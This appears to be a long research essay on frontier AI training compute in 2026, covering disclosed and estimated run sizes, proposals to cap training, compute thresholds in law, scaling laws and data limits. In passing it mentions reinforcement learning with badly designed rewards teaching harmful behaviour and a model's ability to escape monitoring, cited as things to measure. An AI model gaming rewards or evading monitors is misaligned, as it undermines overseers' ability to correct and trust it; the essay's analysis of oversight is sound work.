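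Anthropic's published scores are consistent with this reading but leave little room for it. On the company's index of general capability, Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June, Fable 5.1 174.6 in August, and Opus 5.5 177.4 in September. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scored 179.4. If all four took more than 1e26 FLOP, the smaller models that advanced the frontier must have come out before June or advanced it on another measure, such as cost. If Opus 5.5 took less, training Anthropic's second-highest-scoring release would take three days or less on a site the size of Abilene.

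Nesov's working assumption for Fable 5 is 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. An earlier comment on *my picture of the present in ai* suggested that Mythos was plausibly among the first models large enough to make full use of 1e27 FLOP, which would require about 1.2 trillion active parameters at 120 tokens per parameter. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same pretraining loss, 0.250, so they may share a base model. If they do, the two estimates are for the same pretraining run and differ by about a factor of three.

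Training compute is harder to count for later versions. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with additional pretraining, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5's base model. Under Epoch's convention, the additional pretraining would count towards Fable 5.2's total, but Mythos 5's compute would not count towards Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8's total could therefore be below 1e26 FLOP even if the model depends on a much larger run.

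Nesov guesses that even the strongest of the three internal models gets its advantage from better training methods, and that Anthropic's next step up in size will be the run it has postponed to 2027. Nesov expects about 1.5e27 FLOP for the initial pretraining.

The table shows how much of a site each of these runs would need at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Only the first row comes from a developer.

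| Run | FLOP | Days on one million H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 1e26 | Under 3 | Under 32,000 |
| Opus 4 models, Nesov's revised estimate | 7.3e25 | 2 | 24,000 |
| Fable 5, Nesov's assumption | 3e26 | 9 | 97,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, outside estimate | Almost 1e27 | 29 | 325,000 |
| Anthropic's next model, Nesov's estimate | 1.5e27 | 44 | 487,000 |

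Less than two thirds of New Carlisle's chips could complete even the largest of these runs in 90 days. The site's size therefore did not limit Anthropic's runs in 2026, and it would not limit the next one if Nesov is right. That run would use 1.5e27 FLOP, only 6–10% of the trend value for the end of 2027.

### What other developers have disclosed

OpenAI published figures two weeks before Anthropic, but OpenAI's figures measure pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) count 13 models since GPT-3.5 and find that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. More compute could explain that, but so could better data or better methods.

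The figure of almost 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra therefore remains an outside estimate. Kaplan and McCandlish commented only on estimates for Anthropic's models, so their statements don't show that the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is too high. But if it is too high by a factor of two, GPT-6 Astra used no more compute than Grok 4, and the record for training compute has not risen since July 2025.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have apparently published nothing comparable about their 2026 models. 凤凰网 reports that Google has faced calls to follow the other two companies. SpaceX's stock-market filing names the site where Grok 5 was training, but the location gives only an upper limit on the size of the run. Meta last published detailed figures in 2024, for Llama 3.1.

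Anthropic's statement is thus the best evidence about any developer's runs in 2026, but it isn't enough to determine how large the largest run was. A single run of several times 1e27 FLOP at another company would be consistent with everything Anthropic has disclosed.

### A run postponed for safety

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026). The main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights (the parameter values, which a thief could copy) and its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

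Anthropic will delay the start further if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If pretraining takes three months, it will end in April at the earliest, with reinforcement learning and testing still to come.

The trend of 4–5x growth per year rises by 17–20% in six weeks, so the late start will put the run that much further behind it. All of New Carlisle could perform about 1.1e27 operations in 16-bit arithmetic in that time, nearly three quarters of what Nesov expects the whole run to need.

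The chips probably won't stand idle, since Anthropic can use them for customers, experiments and reinforcement learning on existing models. This flexibility has raised doubts about how much the delay matters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement, and one commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and would have moved its chips to later training anyway. The new internal model from November is equally consistent with that explanation and with Amodei's, because a company can have useful work for its chips and still lose time on its next model.

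Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait slows the cycle between models but doesn't limit the size of a run.

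### Proposals to limit training

A limit that applied to every developer could leave capacity unused for much longer than six weeks. Several proposals that appeared in November would restrict different things.

#### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), presented a proposal for shared limits along with the company's loss figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare models and set common safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

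Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model is at 0.732, according to 凤凰网, and Cotra and Denain find that log-perplexity has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. A limit anywhere near this range would affect the runs of early 2027, though Pachocki has not proposed the range as the first limit.

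Developers would need a common measure to apply a common limit on training, and none exists yet. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models have lower perplexity per token and would appear closer to a fixed limit. OpenAI also measured its models on its own code, which other companies don't have. Developers could solve both problems by measuring loss per character on a shared, secret set of texts.

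Kaplan's objections are harder to fix. 凤凰网's account gives three:

- Pretraining loss misses improvements from reinforcement learning. A limit between the losses of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3, would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.
- Developers could make the loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how they end pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss.
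- Developers would shift their effort to intensive reinforcement learning on smaller base models, where badly designed rewards can teach harmful behaviour.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to AI research.

A limit on loss would restrict large pretraining runs more than large training runs overall. Reinforcement learning counts towards a run's total compute, so a developer that shifted to it could stay above the limit and still set a record in FLOP.

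#### A limit on capabilities or on research compute

Amodei's essay proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing, independent evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. ABC News quotes a further proposal to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve as well. A developer can't measure a model's final capabilities before training it, so a rule that blocks training at a threshold would have to rely on forecasts or on tests during the run.

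Dean and Larsen would instead limit how companies use their chips. Companies would record what every chip does, and an independent auditor would check the records. From January 2027, no more than 15% of a company's compute could go to making AI more capable, including training, experiments and data generation. In their example of a company today, this work takes 64%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year, but they are not very confident in the details.

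Such a cap would still allow a very large run. If OpenAI has 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 15% of them is 1.05 million, enough for 3.2e27 FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training. But OpenAI would have to stop nearly all its other capabilities work during the run. A company that learns more from experiments than from scale would probably choose the experiments, and the cap would then also limit the size of its largest run.

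### Rules that depend on a compute threshold

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both use a threshold of 1e26 FLOP to identify frontier models. The US AI Diffusion Framework used the same threshold to define "controlled models", as Kumar and Manning note. Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training, while capabilities become clear only afterwards. Anthropic's statement means that some models at the frontier now fall below the threshold.

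One response is to lower the threshold to 1e25 FLOP, which the EU's AI Act already uses. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has called for this threshold for large developers since June 2026, which would cover more of its own models. A run of that size costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so Anthropic's proposal would also apply to many small companies if it weren't limited to large developers.

A lower number would also go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a model that takes 3e26 FLOP to train today would take 1e26 in a year and 1e25 in about three years.

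International agreements are harder to verify, because governments have to detect developers who hide their training. The commenter backslashN worries about Plan A, a proposal for governments to monitor every cluster large enough for dangerous training, which could allow them to let developers publish their methods. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation could complete 1e26 FLOP in a year. They would need around 11 MW of IT power, about 1% of a gigawatt site, and would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary data centre in satellite images. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A, so a pause could not last as long.

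Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 1e26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. The most capable models could then remain above the present threshold for a while, even though most models are below it.

According to Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many improvements bring little or no benefit at small scale and more as training compute grows. In a hypothetical example, a method saves 10% of the compute at 1e20 FLOP and 75% at 1e25 FLOP. A secret developer with little compute would gain less from such methods than a frontier company. However, a run of 1e26 FLOP is already large enough for the ones Anthropic used in most of its 2026 models.

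A secret developer would also need to know those methods. Anthropic found them with a fleet of more than a million H100-equivalents, and a developer with 8,000 chips could not repeat that research. If the methods became public, through a leak or under an agreement like Plan A, the developer could use them without repeating the research.

Regulators could look at a company's total compute as well as its individual runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate their compute, and Dean and Larsen's audits would verify such figures. A rule based on total compute would cover Anthropic whether its next model took 1e26 FLOP or 1.5e27. It would not cover a small developer that had copied the methods, so it could only supplement a threshold for single runs.

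## Whether larger pretraining still pays

A company with enough chips for a training run of several times 1e27 FLOP will start one only if the model is worth more than the chips' other uses. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 1e26 FLOP, so at least one leading developer has usually chosen other uses. Whether that changes depends on how much larger pretraining runs still improve models.

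### What the scaling law predicts

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and text. The standard formula is

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. No model's loss can fall below E, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text.

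Google's DeepMind introduced this formula in its Chinchilla study of 2022, which was based on more than 400 training runs. Epoch AI refitted the data in 2024 and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For a run of 1e26 FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the study made popular, the calculation is:

- Size: 9.1e11 parameters and 1.8e13 tokens.
- Penalty for too few parameters: 482 ÷ (9.1e11)^0.348 = 0.033.
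- Penalty for too little text: 2,085 ÷ (1.8e13)^0.366 = 0.029.
- Loss: 1.82 + 0.033 + 0.029 = 1.88.

With ten times the compute, a model can have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on 3.2 times as many tokens. The penalties then fall to 0.022 and 0.019, and the loss falls to 1.86. That removes about a third of the loss above the floor, but only 1% of the total loss. Another tenfold increase would again remove a third of what is left above the floor, or 0.014. Diminishing returns are part of the law, so a smaller gain from each step doesn't mean that scaling has stopped working.

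The largest models in the Chinchilla study had about 16 billion parameters, so applying its formula to a training run at a gigawatt site means extrapolating far beyond the data used to fit it.

### From loss to capability

A fall of 0.02 adds up over a long text, because loss is an average per token and the differences multiply. A model whose loss is 0.02 lower gives a typical 1,000-token text a probability e^20 times higher, or nearly 500 million times. Small differences multiply in a similar way over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in 37% of attempts, rising to 61% if it gets each step right 99.5% of the time.

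The average also doesn't show which tokens have improved. Many tokens in a computer program, such as closing brackets and names that have already appeared, are easy to predict. If most of the improvement is in the few tokens that depend on understanding what the program does, a small change in the average can mean a large change in ability.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how the GPT-4.5 team treated pretraining as compression, reasoning that any model that predicts unseen text well must have found structure in it. The team trusted loss more than benchmark scores. OpenAI's Pachocki argues that later training methods mostly harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict text.

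The scaling law can forecast a run's loss before it starts, but not which abilities will appear at that loss. A company paying for the run wants to know what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's loss scale each capability would fall.

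### The case against larger runs in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4o, in February 2025. It charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the GPT-4o prices listed in the technical notes *GPT-4.5*. The notes conclude that the model's subtle qualities didn't justify its cost, and call it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". GPT-5 followed in August and disappointed many people who had expected another jump like the one to GPT-4. Two weeks later, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* contrasted those doubts with the industry's promises.

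Meanwhile, developers had found a way to improve models with less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and the heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* likens an average year of frontier progress to the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. OpenAI made that improvement in about six months, using less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

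These gains may not continue at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that, within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, models began writing out their reasoning, and users began paying for more computation per answer. One test, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. The gains therefore seem to be largest under the conditions developers have trained for.

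A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues, much like Epoch's forecast for GPT-6, that progress sped up because reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining in scale, which can happen only once. On this view, this catch-up moved progress forward by less than a year, and developers then need larger runs again.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, finds a pattern that fits this. OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled its slope in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which is what a single change of method, adopted at different times, would produce.

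### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until OpenAI published its own measurements in November 2026, outsiders could judge pretraining only from finished models, which also reflect the effects of later training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has measured it on a fixed set of internal code that it keeps out of training.

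| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | About 0.904 |
| First models to solve open mathematical problems | About 0.76 |
| Unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.732 |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.904 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.732 means 48%. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the abilities that came with lower losses, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then mathematical research.

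Loss fell much faster after February 2026. Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 released models, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and the improvement began with GPT-5.3.

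GPT-4.5 is the exception. Mowshowitz finds that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so the larger run did lower the loss, about a year before OpenAI's cheaper models reached the same level. GPT-4.5 was poorly received because it was expensive and had not learned to reason at length, not because the scaling law had stopped holding.

Anthropic's curve also falls over time. A loss of 0.250 for Fable 5 doesn't mean it predicts text better than an OpenAI model at 0.732, because the two companies use different code and tokens.

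### How much of the progress came from pretraining

The most useful comparisons in Kaplan's post are between OpenAI models with nearly the same pretraining loss. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1, an early reasoning model, scores 142.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds o3, which scores 149. o3's loss is also about the same, so almost all of its 22-point gain over GPT-4o must have come after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable.

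These pairs show that later training can add a great deal to an unchanged base, but they leave open what a larger base would add, because OpenAI never released GPT-4.5 with the reasoning training that o3 received. A fair test would give both bases the same reinforcement learning.

Open models allow something closer to that test, because anyone can measure the loss of their base versions. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A linear formula using only the base model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch's index.

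- Frontier of open reasoning models: up 13.3 points a year.
- Models with the same base loss: up 6.9 points a year, or 52% of that.
- Remaining gain, which came with lower base loss: 6.4 points a year.

On these figures, better pretraining accounts for about half of recent progress. The 95% interval for the rest is 35% to 75%, so pretraining's share could be as small as a quarter. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Developers with better base models may be better at everything else too, and the formula would then count some gains from later training as gains from pretraining. Even so, this is the best public evidence that a lower loss still makes a better reasoning model.

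The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices did not accelerate when the decline in loss sped up sevenfold, although they should have if lower loss makes models more capable. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with a much better base might gain less from long reasoning than an older model with a weaker base, so overall capability would keep rising at the same rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

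Another possible reason is that progress came first from reinforcement learning and then from pretraining. From 2024 to 2025, reinforcement learning raised the scores while loss hardly moved. If reinforcement learning contributed less in 2026, just as pretraining began to improve, the indices would have continued on a straight line, even though progress would have slowed without better pretraining.

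### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain consider three possible causes: more compute, better algorithms, and training data that more closely resembles the test. Only an effect from more compute would be direct evidence that larger runs help.

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much improvement there is to explain. The estimate depends on the loss floor for OpenAI's code, which nobody has published, but it must be below 0.68 because Pachocki expects models to reach that level. "Effective compute" below means compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, so a method that halves the compute needed counts as twice the compute. The two middle columns show the expected yearly fall from a loss of 0.90, first if only methods improve, at Epoch's rate of 3x a year, and then if compute also grows 4.5x a year.

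| Assumed floor | Fall per year, methods only | Fall per year, methods and compute | Effective compute needed from 0.904 to 0.732 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 7x |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 10x |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 22x |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 108x |

If the loss floor is near 0.5, the recent fall of 0.156 a year is about what the law predicts when compute follows the 4–5x trend and methods improve as usual. The period before it was unusual because better methods alone should have lowered the loss by at least 0.05 a year, more than twice the 0.022 that Cotra and Denain measured. OpenAI seems to have used its better methods to make models cheaper at about the same loss.

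That fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem with a model called Spud in about March 2026. The company could then apply two years of research at once and use computing capacity that had grown since. Methods improving 3x a year make a factor of nine over two years. With a floor of 0.5, OpenAI would have needed only about 2.5 times more pretraining compute to supply the rest. gw thinks any other explanation has to do better than this one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

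The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first on OpenAI's curve, is a reason for caution. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-3.5. With a floor of 0.5, the law predicts a drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.84, but GPT-4 reached only 0.91. GPT-3.5 may have had an advantage on this test because OpenAI had trained its base model on a lot of code. If loss on this code really responds so weakly to compute, the drop in loss in 2026 would have required several hundred times more effective compute. More compute and better methods could hardly have produced that increase in one year, so a change in the training data would have to explain much of the drop.

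Closer training data is a realistic possibility. Developers now train more on code because they sell coding agents, and this would lower the loss on OpenAI's code more than on other text. Ivanov looked for this effect in open models by measuring loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures agreed closely, which is good evidence that a focus on code doesn't distort comparisons between open models, though OpenAI's test uses code from a single company.

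The measurement could be wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produces 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 5% for a model of the same quality, for example from 0.86 to 0.905. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the curve understates progress in 2024 by about as much as the loss fell in two years at the old rate. The change in tokenization came too early to explain the break in 2026.

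OpenAI could settle most of these questions with three more sets of figures:

- **The pretraining compute of each model.** If it jumped in 2026, the scaling law would show how much of the fall it explains.
- **Loss on other kinds of text, measured per character.** An equally fast fall on novels, scientific papers and other companies' code would rule out closer training data and a change of tokens.
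- **Loss of small models trained with old and new methods on the same compute.** The difference between them would measure better methods directly.

### Better methods against more compute

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Epoch's rates make this plausible only since early 2025. Before then, training compute grew 4.5x a year and methods improved 3x, so compute supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Since then, the record for training compute has grown only about 1.5x a year, and at that rate methods supply 73%. Kaplan's statement therefore partly reflects how companies chose to use their chips, and doesn't by itself prove that a larger run would have brought little improvement.

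"Algorithmic progress" also includes better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of better text from that of better training recipes by training small models on combinations of public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, the newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of 44, or 1.9x a year. That is well below Epoch's 3x, but Patel and Han looked only at pretraining and couldn't include the companies' secret methods.

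They warn against concluding that recipes matter little. A small model has limited capacity, so it gains a lot from clean text, while a large one can absorb more material of mixed quality. Many new designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, which would otherwise have become unstable, run out of memory or taken too long. A test at 1e19 FLOP, ten million times smaller than a run of 1e26, can't measure that benefit.

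A technique that greatly improves the training of a small model may help a large one much less. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a larger gain than all the others since 2025 combined, by giving the model hints about which tokens had followed similar short sequences. A large model would probably gain far less from such hints because it has already learned most short sequences. The result also shows that a developer can lower the loss by improving easy predictions, without necessarily making the model better at reasoning.

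Better training methods only partly replace compute. A company that learns to train an equally good model with a third of the compute can save the other two thirds, or it can use as much compute as before and get a better model. Anthropic mostly saved the compute in 2026. Training a better model becomes more attractive when rivals have found the same methods, because scale is then one of the few advantages left.

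### Enough text for a larger run

A training run needs text as well as chips. How much text it needs depends on the number of tokens per parameter, and developers use more than the 20 in the Chinchilla rule. The table shows a pretraining run of 6e27 FLOP, roughly what all of Colossus 2 could do in four months at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The table counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token.

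| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the Chinchilla rule | 7.1 trillion | 141 trillion |
| 60, Nesov's revised assumption for Claude Opus 4 | 4.1 trillion | 245 trillion |
| 120, Nesov's earlier assumption | 2.9 trillion | 346 trillion |
| 2,000 | 0.7 trillion | 1,410 trillion |

The last row is an extreme case. Patel and Han say developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to save computation in reinforcement learning and serving customers.

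Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public text written by people could supply about 300 trillion tokens of training data, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate adjusts for poor quality and already includes the gain from training on the same text more than once. A run of 6e27 FLOP at 60 tokens per parameter would need most of those 300 trillion tokens. At the same ratio, ten times more compute needs only 3.2 times as much text, but a run of 6e28 FLOP would still need about 775 trillion tokens.

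Developers have far less text in carefully selected collections. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, and Nvidia used 25 trillion for Nemotron 3 Super. A developer with a limited collection can train on it several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this costs in some 400 training runs. Their formula for k passes over U different tokens is

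effective tokens = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(k − 1) ÷ 15.4))].

The first few repetitions are worth almost as much as new text, and later ones are worth less and less. For a run on 245 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

| Different tokens | Passes | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 2.5 | 238 trillion |
| 50 trillion | 4.9 | 222 trillion |
| 15.6 trillion | 15.7 | 163 trillion |

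Even in the last row, the scaling law predicts that wasting a third of the text raises the loss by only about 0.002, or 12% of the improvement from the last tenfold increase in compute. Training a small model heavily would waste more, because reaching 1,410 trillion tokens with 50 trillion unique ones would take 28 passes, and half of the text would be wasted. The data limit therefore favors larger models trained on fewer tokens per parameter, which cost more to serve.

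Muennighoff and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may memorise repeated text sooner. Choosing only the best text makes the problem worse because there is less of it. Patel and Han point to evidence that dozens of passes over a small, clean collection give worse results than fewer passes over a larger one of lower average quality.

Text written by other models could fill the gap, and companies already use it widely. Patel and Han did not test whether it can enlarge a training collection without hurting the model. If it can't, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, but they have no particular reason to think it can't. For a run of 6e27 FLOP, the public evidence suggests that the shortage of data will make the result somewhat worse than the scaling law predicts, but won't prevent the run.

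### What a gigawatt-scale run would have to show

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a training run of 6e27 FLOP would cost about $8.4 billion in 16-bit arithmetic, or half that in 8-bit. The 16-bit cost is not far below what Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. The run would use six times the compute of a 1e27 FLOP run. If methods improve 3x a year, a rival could reach the same effective compute with 1e27 FLOP about twenty months later. Larger pretraining pays if a lead of that length, or the abilities that come with it, is worth the additional $7 billion that the larger run would cost in 16-bit.

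The loss would give the earliest evidence. With unchanged methods, six times the compute should reduce the loss above the floor by 27%. On OpenAI's test, the loss would fall from 0.732 to about 0.70 if the floor is 0.6, or to about 0.67 if the floor is 0.5. A fall of that size on several kinds of text would show that the scaling law still holds. If the loss stayed above 0.72, either the law no longer holds at this scale or repeated text hurts training more than small experiments suggest.

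GPT-4.5 showed that a lower loss isn't enough to justify a larger pretraining run. The larger model would have about 2.4 times as many parameters, so each token would cost about 2.4 times as much to generate. For the same price, the smaller model could write about 2.4 times as much reasoning before it answers. The decisive test is to compare the two models after the same reinforcement learning and with the same budget per task. The larger run was worthwhile if its model does better then, or if it solves problems that the smaller model can't solve however long it reasons. Equal scores would count against further scaling, even if the larger model had a record low loss.

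No developer has published such a comparison at the frontier, and a company might not sell its largest model. It could instead use the model to write training text for smaller ones, so customers would see only better small models. Outsiders would then have to judge by the size of the company's next training runs. OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with a smaller run for GPT-5, then returned to a larger one for GPT-6. If a company has seen the results of a gigawatt-scale run and orders a still larger one, it has probably found that larger pretraining is still worthwhile. A return to runs of 1e26 FLOP while its sites keep growing would probably mean that it has found a better use for the chips.
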